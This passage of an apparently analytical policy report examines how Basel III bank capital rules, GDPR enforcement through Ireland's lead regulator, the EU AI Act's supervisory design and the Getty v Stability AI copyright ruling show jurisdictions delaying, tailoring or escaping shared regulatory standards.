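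The EU has also softened the standard calculation on which the floor is based. Few European companies have a credit rating, and the standard method gives most unrated companies a risk weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use 65% in the floor calculation for unrated companies that their own models rate as safe. If such companies made up €40 billion of the example bank's €100 billion, that part would fall to €26 billion and the total to €86 billion. Even a full 72.5% floor would then require only €6.2 billion of capital. Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, reported in October that the French supervisor was pushing for lasting relief and that its Finnish and Dutch counterparts were resisting.

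### The trading-book rules

A bank's trading book holds positions it plans to sell soon or uses to hedge, while its banking book holds mainly loans it intends to keep. Before the 2008 crisis, banks put complex, hard-to-sell credit products in the trading book, where these products required less capital. The new rules, which bankers call the FRTB after the Committee's Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, define the boundary between the two books more strictly. They also prevent a bank from lowering its capital requirement by moving a position from one book to the other.

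The rules also change how models measure risk. The old measure, value at risk, was the loss a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. It did not measure how bad those days could be. The new measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For example, suppose that on each of the 25 worst of 1,000 simulated days, one trading desk loses €20 million, while another loses €20 million on 20 of its 25 worst days and €200 million on the other five. Both have a value at risk of €20 million, but the expected shortfall is €20 million for the first and €56 million for the second.

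A bank must also get permission to use its models for each trading desk. One test compares the profits and losses that the risk model explains with those the desk reports, and a desk that fails must use the standard method. Banks must hold extra capital for any price with too few real transactions to model reliably. These conditions have discouraged many banks from using models at all.

### How the members grade one another

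The Committee cannot fine members, but it can publish a grade for their rules. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), by Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, describes how the Committee's peer reviews work. A team from other jurisdictions compares a member's rules with the Basel text and estimates how any differences affect a sample of banks. A second team and a review board then check the work, and the published report includes the member's reply. A Canadian supervisor led the 2014 review of the EU, and a Swiss one led the review of the United States. Five of the other seven people on the team reviewing the United States came from the European Commission or national authorities in the EU.

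The reviewers grade each component of the capital rules on a four-step scale and then give an overall grade. The Basel Committee published its EU and US results on 5 December 2014, in *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014) and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded* (2014).

| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
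| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The overall grades differ more than the counts because the grades depend on how much each departure matters. Two American components, securitisation and the standard method for trading risk, were weak because the Dodd-Frank Act bars banking rules from referring to credit ratings. The reviewers judged that the American departures had only a limited effect on financial stability and fair competition, but they found that the EU's rules lacked key provisions. The seven other jurisdictions the Committee had reviewed by then, including China and Brazil, were all compliant.

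These reviews cover a country's implementation of the standard, but not how strictly its supervisors enforce the rules or whether its banks have enough capital.

### Insurers, small firms and the EU's defence

European rules depart from Basel in their treatment of banks that own insurers. Under the Basel text, a bank must generally deduct its investment in an insurer from its capital, because the insurer already counts the same money as protection against its own losses. Otherwise, a single loss could use up capital that both companies rely on. Finextra's *Consequences of PRA implementation of CRD IV* reports that the British regulator insisted on deduction for this reason.

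France, whose large banks own insurers, lobbied for something milder, and the EU agreed to it in 2012 under Denmark's presidency of the Council. This "Danish compromise" lets financial conglomerates, with their supervisor's permission, treat an investment in an insurer as a risk-weighted asset instead of deducting it from capital. The law firm De Brauw's *The Danish Compromise revisited* (2026) calculates the saving. Deducting a €100 investment reduces the bank's capital by €100. With a risk weight of 250% and a target capital ratio of 13%, the same investment requires only €32.50 of capital (250% × 13% × €100).

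Banks then tried to extend the exception to businesses that were not insurers. The Italian bank Banco BPM and the French bank BNP Paribas each arranged to buy an asset manager through its insurance arm, so that the purchase would receive the lighter treatment. The ECB gave a negative opinion on both plans in 2025. In January 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to write the EU's detailed rules, confirmed the strict reading. Both banks went ahead with their purchases anyway. The ECB could stop banks from widening the exception but could not remove it, because legislators had written it into law.

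The other departure reduces the capital banks need for loans to small and medium-sized firms. Basel III raised the basic requirement from 8% to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets, including a new buffer. The EU multiplied the requirement for small loans to these firms by 0.7619, which brings 10.5% back to 8%. A bank with €100 million of risk-weighted loans of this kind therefore needs €2.5 million less capital. The EU later added a smaller discount for larger loans.

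In its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), the European Commission defended the small-firm discount as a deliberate choice by legislators to protect lending, growth and jobs. It said some adaptation was inevitable because the EU applies rules meant for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. It added that all 20 banks in the sample had far more capital than the minimum, even after correcting for the departures, and that some disagreements were about how to interpret the Basel text.

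Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were angrier. In a joint statement that Bruegel quotes, they called the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency". Bruegel replied that the G20's political leaders, including the EU's own, had repeatedly endorsed Basel III.

The insurance exception hurt the EU's grade less than Bruegel had expected, since the reviewers rated that component largely compliant. The EU received its worst mark for a third departure, which exempted swaps with non-financial companies and public bodies from a Basel III capital requirement. The requirement covers the risk that a swap loses value because the other party's finances deteriorate. A bank's swap with an airline, for example, can lose value this way even if the airline never defaults. All three departures remained in the law the EU passed in 2024, a decade after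 the grade.

### What the members have adopted

By 30 September 2026, three-quarters of Basel Committee members, excluding Russia, had published rules for the whole final package, according to the Committee. The next table shows the share of members in which each part was in force, alongside the Committee's figures for a year earlier. The 2025 figure in the last row comes from a Risk.net article, *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*.

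| Part of the final package | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | About 80% | About 85% |
| Capital for changes in the credit quality of swap clients | Nearly 70% | Nearly 70% |
| Trading-book rules | Nearly 40% | Over 40% |
| Everything | About a third | 47% |

The Committee expects adoption to be nearly complete in the first half of 2027. The adoption figures overstate adoption because they count a member as having an output floor even if the floor is still at a transitional level, like the EU's 55%. They also don't measure how closely each national version follows the Basel text, which the peer reviews assess.

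Those reviews are years behind. In December 2025 the Committee finished grading its members on two older standards, which cover stable funding and limits on large exposures to a single borrower. The UK was largely compliant with both, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In October 2026 the Committee published reviews of the leverage ratio, a minimum capital requirement that ignores risk weights, for countries including Japan, Switzerland and the UK. Its reviews of the EU and the United States on the new rules for risk-weighted assets are due in the second quarter of 2029, more than 11 years after the 2017 agreement.

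### How each delay justified the next

The chain of delays started in the United States. In July 2023 the three US agencies proposed their version of the final package, which they estimated would raise the requirement for the highest-quality capital by 16% at the affected banking groups. The banks campaigned against it, including through television advertisements. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a plan that would instead raise the requirement by 9% for the largest banks. The agencies never formally issued that plan, and after Donald Trump won the election that November, nobody abroad could tell what would replace it.

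The EU's 2024 banking regulation lets the European Commission postpone the trading-book rules by up to two years if other major jurisdictions fall behind, and grant temporary relief for up to three years. In July 2024 the Commission postponed the rules from January 2025 to January 2026, and in June 2025 it postponed them again, to January 2027. Both times it cited uncertainty about the United States and the need for fair competition. The rest of the EU's package, including the output floor, took effect in January 2025.

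In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, postponed the whole package by a year, to January 2027, so that it could see what the United States would do. The following month Canada's supervisor, which had already introduced an output floor, paused increases to it indefinitely. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, the supervisor blamed uncertainty about when other jurisdictions would fully apply their own floors. The PRA published its final rules in January 2026 and kept the 2027 start, but gave banks until 2028 to apply the part on trading models.

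On 19 March 2026 the US agencies replaced the 2023 plan with much lighter proposals. The largest American banks now calculate their capital twice, once by a standard method and once with internal models. The proposals would require only one calculation, which would not use internal models for credit risk. They would also exempt more banks from the market-risk rules by raising the threshold from $1 billion to $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities, according to Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investment newsletter. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, noted that the agencies had set no deadline for banks to comply.

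The proposals also reject the output floor (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe's next chore*). This departure from Basel III is smaller than it sounds, because a floor has little to limit if banks can't use models for credit risk. But it helps European banks argue that they alone face the constraint.

The EU adjusted its trading rules again. In May, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would start work later in the year on lasting changes, to keep competition with the United States fair. The Commission had used up its two years of postponement, so in June it granted temporary relief. This has done little to persuade banks to use internal models, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). On 3 December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission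 would probably drop a discount for banks that use the standard method. Dealers wanted credit for spreading their risks across different kinds of asset.

In early December 2026 the three jurisdictions stood as follows.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and operational risk | In force since January 2025 | Final rules, due to start in January 2027 | Proposed, final vote scheduled |
| Output floor | 55%, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | 60% from January 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Absent from the proposals |
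| Trading-book rules | Due in January 2027 with temporary relief, permanent changes planned | Due in January 2027, models in 2028 | Proposed, final vote scheduled |

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's current head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finalise the American rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Gayed cites an official notice that schedules the vote for 10 December.

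### Why waiting can spread

Governments can end up waiting for one another even if all of them want the standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments each value safer banks at 3. Adopting the rule costs a government 1 if the other adopts it too, but 4 if it adopts alone, because its banks then lose business to foreign rivals. Each gains 2 if both adopt, a government that adopts alone loses 1, and one that waits gets nothing. If a government puts the chance that the other will adopt at q, adopting is worth

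2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

which is positive only if q is above one third. A setback in one country that lowers q can therefore stop another from acting, although its view of the standard hasn't changed. If the government that waits also wins business from the one that acts, and this is worth more than 2, waiting is better even when the other is certain to adopt.

Europe's record fits the first version better. The EU applied its credit-risk rules and its output floor without the United States, and the UK settled its final rules before the new US proposals appeared. Both delayed because they were unsure what the United States would do, and the EU delayed longest on its rules for trading, where its banks compete most directly with American ones.

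The countercyclical buffer avoids this problem through reciprocity: each member must apply another member's buffer rate to its own banks. The output floor has no such rule. Britain cannot impose its floor on the worldwide business of JP Morgan, so British banks can always point to a competitor that has no floor. An international AI standard with staggered national start dates would face the same difficulty, because a developer could ask its government to wait for the slowest state.

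The EU has departed from Basel III, but it adopted the previous standard, Basel II, quickly and criticised the United States for delaying. Bruegel argued in 2014 that a jurisdiction gains influence over future standards by complying with existing ones, and that the EU was losing this advantage. It also warned that other governments would cite Europe's departures to justify their own.

### The effect on capital

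The best international estimates come from the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026), which uses banks' figures for June 2025. If every country applied the agreed text in full, minimum requirements for Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' money) would rise by 1.7% on average at large international banks. They would rise by 1.0% in Europe and by 3.9% outside Europe and the Americas, but fall by 1.7% in the Americas. Most of the increase comes from higher requirements for trading.

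The European figure understates the total increase in required capital, because EU banks had already moved to the new rules for everything except trading. The estimates also vary a lot from one half-year to the next. For the roughly 30 banks that matter most to the world financial system, the increase was 0.4% in June 2025 and 1.8% six months later, according to *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026).

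The American figure suggests that the 2023 US proposal was stricter than the agreed text. If that text would lower requirements in the Americas, most of the proposal's 16% increase probably came from American additions or from older American rules that it kept. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Committee's sample had only 13 banks in the Americas, some of them outside the United States, and measured a slightly different kind of capital. But they support a complaint, reported in Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026), that the American framework went well beyond the Basel text.

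The March 2026 proposals would cut requirements by about 5%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). Gayed quotes the agencies' estimate that Tier 1 requirements would fall by 7.1% for lenders with under $100 billion of assets. A government can thus lower capital requirements at home and still claim to have implemented Basel III.

### Fair competition, local needs and shared risk

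The banks argue for delay because trading is a global business. A French and an American bank compete for the same swap with the same client, so if only the French bank needs extra capital, it must charge more or earn less. The business could then shift to the American bank while the risk remained in the system. The G20's derivatives reform supports this argument. Gandré and colleagues found that the United States permanently lost swaps business by acting first.

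The cost of going first looks modest, however. Banks in the Committee's June 2025 sample would have needed only €1 billion of additional capital in total to meet the final standard, while the large international banks earned €182 billion after tax in the first half of that year. The €1 billion understates the burden, because banks prefer to keep a margin above the minimum and the extra cost falls heavily on particular trading desks. Even so, the burden seems a small reason to delay a rule by two years and then redesign it.

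Delay also harms investors and other countries. Investors cannot compare a European bank's capital ratio with a Japanese bank's if Europe and Japan calculate it differently. Bruegel objected mainly that the EU's departures from the agreed standard made banks look stronger than they would under it and left investors to guess by how much. Other countries also share the damage if a large bank fails.

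States have a stronger case for tailoring the standard than for delaying it. European companies depend more on bank loans than American ones, and few have credit ratings, so a standard method built around ratings treats many sound European firms as risky. Some Americans also wanted rules better suited to their own market. *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the March proposals.

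Tailoring rules for small lenders does not conflict with the shared standard, which covers only large international banks. Bruegel pointed out that the EU could have avoided the bad grade by limiting its concessions to small and medium-sized banks. It chose to give them to its largest banks as well. The exemption for companies' swaps is the hardest to defend as help for small lenders, because most of Europe's 8,000 banks do little derivatives business, and the main beneficiaries are large dealers and their corporate clients.

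## EU data protection law and the regulator where a company has its headquarters

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. EU governments could not delay or weaken it at home as they did with Basel III, because an EU regulation binds companies directly, with the same text in every member state. National authorities still enforce it, and one country's authority takes the lead for a company that operates across Europe.

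### The lead authority

Without a lead authority, a social network could face some 30 investigations of the same feature and receive conflicting orders. The GDPR's "one-stop shop" is meant to prevent this by having one national authority lead each cross-border case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), on which the national authorities sit, treats a case as cross-border if a company processes data in several countries or substantially affects people in several. The lead authority is the one where the company has its "main establishment" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 56 GDPR Competence of the lead supervisory authority*). That is normally the company's central administration in the EU. Other authorities can still handle purely local cases.

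Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland (The Irish Times, 2023), so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the largest cases. Several of these companies arrived long before the GDPR, attracted by a 12.5% corporate tax rate and an English-speaking workforce inside the EU market, so their presence is weak evidence that they sought a lenient privacy regulator. But a company can still choose its regulator with almost no risk to its sales, because a company based in Dublin can serve customers in Berlin as freely as one based in Berlin. In the relocation inequality, p (the chance of losing a market) is therefore close to zero for a move within the EU.

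A business cannot choose its EU data protection regulator just by setting up a letterbox company. Official guidelines quoted by the law firm Bird & Bird state that the GDPR "does not permit 'forum shopping'" and require real management activity at the main establishment. The ECB made a similar demand of banks that booked trades in the euro area but left their traders in London. A company that puts real managers in Dublin, however, gets the Irish regulator.

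A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it. OpenAI was in this position in spring 2023, when the Italian authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month. In February 2024 OpenAI made a Dublin company responsible for its European users' data, and the DPC became its lead authority. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to open a European office, but the move reduced its exposure to the Italian authority.

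### How a case proceeds

Suppose an Austrian complains in Vienna about an app run from Dublin. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the DPC, which investigates and writes a draft decision, including any fine. The DPC sends the draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If one objects, the DPC can revise the draft or refer the dispute to the Board. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if two months pass without a decision. The DPC must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

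A national data protection authority that thinks a case is urgent can impose measures in its own country for up to three months and ask the European Data Protection Board to make them permanent. Norway's authority did this in 2023 over Meta's targeted advertising, and the Board instructed Ireland's Data Protection Commission to take final measures.

The WhatsApp case was the first in which the Board made the DPC raise a large fine. In December 2018 the DPC began examining whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. Two years later it circulated a draft with a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Eight authorities objected, as the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* records. In July 2021 the Board told the DPC to increase the fine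 and to take account of the turnover of WhatsApp's parent, Facebook. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

The Board intervened more heavily in the case on Meta's data transfers. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that American surveillance law did not adequately protect Europeans' data, but Facebook kept sending their data to the United States under standard contractual clauses. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US* reports that the inquiry began in August 2020, but litigation in the Irish High Court halted it until May 2021. In its draft decision of July 2022, the regulator found the transfers unlawful and proposed ordering Meta to suspend them, but did not propose a fine.

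Four of the 47 other authorities objected. All four wanted a fine, and two also wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already transferred. The DPC replied that anything beyond a suspension would exceed what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary". The Board sided with the objectors in April 2023. According to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023), the Board required the DPC to impose a fine with a starting point between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, and to order Meta to stop unlawfully processing the transferred data, including storing it, within six months. The DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, still the largest GDPR fine.

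The DPC's draft was less lenient than the lack of a fine suggests. It proposed suspending Facebook's data transfers to the United States, which would have threatened the company's ability to operate in Europe, and none of the other authorities objected to that part. The suspension had little effect because the European Commission approved a new legal basis for the transfers in July 2023, before the deadline.

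### Who decides what to investigate

A lead authority can also protect a company by investigating too narrowly. In 2018 people in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained through NOYB, a privacy group, about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their data. Meta argued that it didn't need consent because the processing was part of its contract with users. The DPC largely accepted this argument in its draft decisions, but the Board rejected it in December 2022. The Board also told the DPC to open new investigations into whether the services processed sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation.

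The DPC changed its decisions but challenged in court the Board's order to investigate further. It argued that the Board could settle disputes about a draft decision but could not direct an independent authority's inquiries. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025 in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*.

The court reasoned that the GDPR defines objections broadly enough to cover gaps in a draft, and that the convenience of a one-stop shop cannot take precedence over people's right to data protection, according to McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*. The law firm is sceptical of the first argument, because EU bodies normally have only the powers legislators give them, and the court inferred this power partly from the absence of a prohibition. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers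 dismissed* quotes the court as limiting the Board's use of the power to cases where the lead authority's analysis has "a clearly identified shortcoming".

The Board's own guidelines leave a larger gap. Under them, the Board can order a wider investigation if the case began with a complaint, but not if the lead authority opened it on its own initiative. A lead authority that wanted to control the scope could therefore open the inquiry itself. The court did not address this distinction.

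### Fines by country

Ireland is the strictest enforcer in Europe when measured by fines. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts total fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion, of which Ireland imposed €4.04 billion, France €1.1 billion and Luxembourg €747 million. Ireland issued eight of the ten largest fines. Nearly all of Luxembourg's total comes from a single fine on Amazon, which has its European headquarters there.

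The next table, from the EDPB's annual report for 2025, shows how differently the authorities work. The averages are calculated from its figures.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
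| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| Luxembourg | 7 | €0.2 million | €31,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €900 |

Almost all of Ireland's total comes from one €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring Europeans' data to China. The totals mostly reflect where large companies have their headquarters, so they are a poor measure of how strict each regulator is.

France's total includes fines under a separate EU law on cookies and electronic messages, which has no one-stop shop. In September 2025 the French authority used that law to fine Google €325 million and the retailer Shein €150 million without going through the Irish regulator. A national authority can act against a company headquartered elsewhere when it enforces a rule that the lead-authority system does not cover.

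In the WhatsApp and Meta transfer cases alone, the Board's corrections raised the final fines €1.375 billion above the DPC's highest proposals. That difference is about a third of the total fines the DPC has imposed.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, updated in April 2026, the DPC had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion it had imposed in fines. Under Irish law, the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Eleven fines on technology companies, worth just over €4 billion, were under appeal, including WhatsApp's from 2021. The largest sum the DPC had collected was €17 million, from Meta.

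The appeals may take even longer after a ruling of February 2026. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that WhatsApp can challenge the Board's decision directly in the EU courts, as well as challenging the DPC's final decision in Ireland. It sent the case back to the General Court, which had wrongly refused to hear it in 2022. More than seven years after the inquiry began, no EU court had ruled on whether the Board was right. Meta's companies and TikTok had seven similar challenges pending.

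### Capture, delay and the Irish reply

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, has made the most detailed case against the DPC. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) calls Ireland the "bottleneck" of European enforcement. It found that the Board had overruled 67% of the DPC's decisions on EU-wide investigations. There were few such decisions, so the percentage depends heavily on how they are counted, and the first version of the report gave 75%. ICCL's *Irish Big Tech enforcement in 2023* (2024) found that more than half of the DPC's decisions against large technology companies had taken over four years.

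The ICCL's figures leave out complaints that the DPC settled amicably, which were 83% of the cross-border complaints it concluded, according to The Irish Times. A settlement can give a complainant a quick answer, but it produces no finding against the company, so it does little about a practice that affects millions of other users.

Helen Dixon, who headed the DPC until 2024, rejected criticism that it was too soft on big tech, telling the broadcaster RTÉ that the evidence "simply flies in the face of those criticisms". The DPC concluded 17 large inquiries in 2022 and imposed more than €1 billion in fines, according to RTÉ's *Data watchdog rejects criticism that it is too soft on big tech*. Dixon also rejected the word "overruled", as ICCL acknowledges in its *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023). She said that critics of the DPC's speed understood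 little about the difficulty of establishing facts and following fair procedures, according to Business Post's *Data Protection Commissioner rejects criticism over speed of investigations*.

Her point about procedure has some force, because a company that can spend freely on lawyers will exploit any error. The DPC was also small for its task. It told the EDPB (2023) that it had 145 staff in 2020 and 220 in 2023, on a budget of €26.6 million. Its fine on Meta that year was 45 times its budget. Its workload is still growing, with 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

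Some critics go further and allege capture, meaning that the regulator serves the companies it supervises. Lancieri and colleagues assert that technology companies "successfully captured the Irish privacy regulator" to prevent enforcement, but offer no evidence in their article. The charge resurfaced in September 2025, when the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former executive of Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of three commissioners. The ICCL complained to the European Commission, which said it had no power over such appointments, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). The Irish justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with the process, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*.

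Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) repeatedly proposed milder penalties than its peers wanted, and took years to do so. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but also with an understaffed regulator that expected to defend every decision in court. Ireland has an interest in keeping companies that pay a large share of its corporate tax.

The Board seems to have changed how the DPC behaves. The Board issued no binding decisions in 2025, though the authorities closed 572 one-stop-shop cases that year, and it presents the lack of disputes as a sign of growing consensus. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million without the Board forcing it to, whereas in 2020 it had thought €50 million was enough for WhatsApp. Open ship registries changed in a similar way when port inspectors began detaining their ships, although the pressure on Ireland came from other regulators' votes rather than the loss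 of customers.

### Deadlines for the lead authority

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) tries to reduce delays by giving a lead authority 15 months to submit a draft decision, with one extension of up to 12 months for complex cases. Within the first three months, the lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues, including the scope of the investigation and any penalties it can already foresee. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the Board must decide it early so that the lead authority does not spend years investigating the wrong issues.

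If an authority misses an extended deadline, any other authority that has warned of a need to act can impose provisional measures in its own country without proving that the matter is urgent.

The reform will speed up cases less than it appears to. WhatsApp's draft decision took two years, which is within the 27 months that the new rules allow. A late decision remains valid, and the regulation does not address appeals in national courts, which are holding up most of the Irish fines. The regulation applies from 2 April 2027, and its deadlines for draft decisions cover only complaints and investigations that begin after that date. In May 2026 Dixon, by then a consultant, told a conference that enforcement was still fragmented and that some of the biggest cases were still unresolved, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026).

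### National authorities under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides enforcement differently. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities enforce most of these rules. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the Act. These models can perform many tasks, and developers build them into chatbots and other products.

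For high-risk systems, the AI Act follows EU product-safety law and, unlike the GDPR, has no lead authority. If the Spanish authority finds that a recruitment tool breaks the rules, it can restrict the tool in Spain even if the supplier is based in Dublin. It must inform the other member states, and if one of them or the Commission objects within three months, the Commission decides. This is closer to port inspection than to the GDPR's one-stop shop, because a supplier cannot avoid a strict authority by having its headquarters elsewhere.

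The Act still leaves companies some choice. Where it requires an outside body to certify a system, the supplier can choose any approved body in the EU, as a shipowner chooses a classification society. Developers can also choose among national sandboxes. But most suppliers of high-risk systems will assess their own products, so inspection after the product is on sale matters more.

The Act required each state, by 2 August 2025, to name authorities to carry out that inspection and to give them adequate money and expertise. Most states missed the deadline, including Germany, the largest. Those that acted chose very different models. Spain had already created a dedicated agency, while Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators. The Act's bans had applied since February 2025, but nobody could enforce them in a state that had no authority.

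In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for all member states, citing the late designation of national authorities and missing technical standards. The postponement became law in July 2026, so states that had prepared on time had to wait for those that had not. With Basel III, by contrast, governments waited for foreign competitors.

As of December 2026, national authorities can therefore enforce the bans, where such authorities exist, but not the high-risk duties.

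### Brussels as the only supervisor

That delay did not apply to the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025 developers have had to document new models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for four months, which is too short a time to build an enforcement record that can be compared with Ireland's.

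Central supervision prevents developers from choosing their regulator within the EU. A developer that moves its European headquarters from Dublin to Paris keeps the same supervisor. A developer with no European office also has that supervisor, because the rules apply to any model on the EU market. The November 2025 proposal also sought to have the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervise most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as chatbots.

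But companies and governments that want lighter enforcement can now focus their pressure on one body, the Commission. It is also a less independent supervisor than the DPC is meant to be. The GDPR forbids data protection authorities from taking instructions from anyone, whereas the Commission also negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry. The US commerce secretary was able to link relief from steel tariffs to changes in digital rules because the Commission handles both trade and digital regulation.

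European companies lobby too. Lancieri and colleagues think that Mistral, the French AI developer, has had some success in steering EU policy towards its own interests. In late 2023, while legislators were negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for models like Mistral's with self-regulation. They failed, but their attempt shows that a developer with a sympathetic home government can put pressure on EU legislators without relocating.

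The Commission supervises large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and its record with them suggests that such pressure does not always prevent enforcement. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, two years after opening proceedings. Later that month the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the act. No US government had reacted so strongly to any of Ireland's fines, though several were much larger.

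Central supervision also removes the check that worked best under the GDPR, national authorities' power to challenge each other's decisions. Objections from four authorities were enough to start the process that led to Meta being fined €1.2 billion instead of nothing. National authorities can ask the Commission to act on a general-purpose model, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous one, but neither can overrule the Commission if it decides to do nothing.

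## Training an AI model in one country and selling it in another

The AI Act covers a developer in San Francisco if it offers its model in Europe. Each country's copyright law, by contrast, covers copying on its own territory. Training a model involves a lot of copying, because the developer must download text or images and hold them in memory while the model learns from them. A developer can train a model in a country that permits this copying and then sell it elsewhere. Getty Images, a picture agency, asked an English court whether selling such a model can infringe copyright in the country of sale.

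### Getty Images v Stability AI

In August 2022, Stability AI, a company registered in England, helped release Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty sued in January 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model.

Stable Diffusion had connections to several countries. Academics in Munich and Heidelberg did the underlying research. LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, compiled the training dataset, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. Stability supplied computing power from Amazon machines outside the United Kingdom.

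British law lets people copy works for data mining without permission only if the research is non-commercial, so training Stable Diffusion in Britain would probably have infringed copyright. The High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Getty dropped its claim over training shortly before closing submissions in June 2025, accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. The court made no finding about where the training happened. Its later order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), dismissed the claim but noted that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided the claim.

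The court did not find that Stability used foreign computers to avoid British copyright law. Renting machines from an American cloud company is ordinary practice, but a developer that did want to avoid the law could rent them too, at almost no extra cost.

Getty still had a claim about imports. British law forbids a business to import an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. This stops someone from pressing pirated records abroad and shipping them in. Getty argued that the rule also covered Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what a model produces.

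The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so downloading a model can count as importing it. But she ruled that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point, and the weights never had. The weights of the first version take up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less than the dataset, which takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, the court had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held copied material. Getty's lawyer warned that people could get round copyright by copying abroad and importing the results. Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant the import rule to cover a product that was not itself a copy.

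Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some versions of the model could put its watermark on pictures generated for users in the UK. That claim concerned use in the UK, so it did not matter where the model was trained.

In *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, Gringras and Righini (2025) concluded that companies training models outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) wrote that if Getty had won its claim about imports, all generative AI trained on unlicensed copyright material could have infringed copyright when someone downloaded it in the UK.

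### The appeal and its limits

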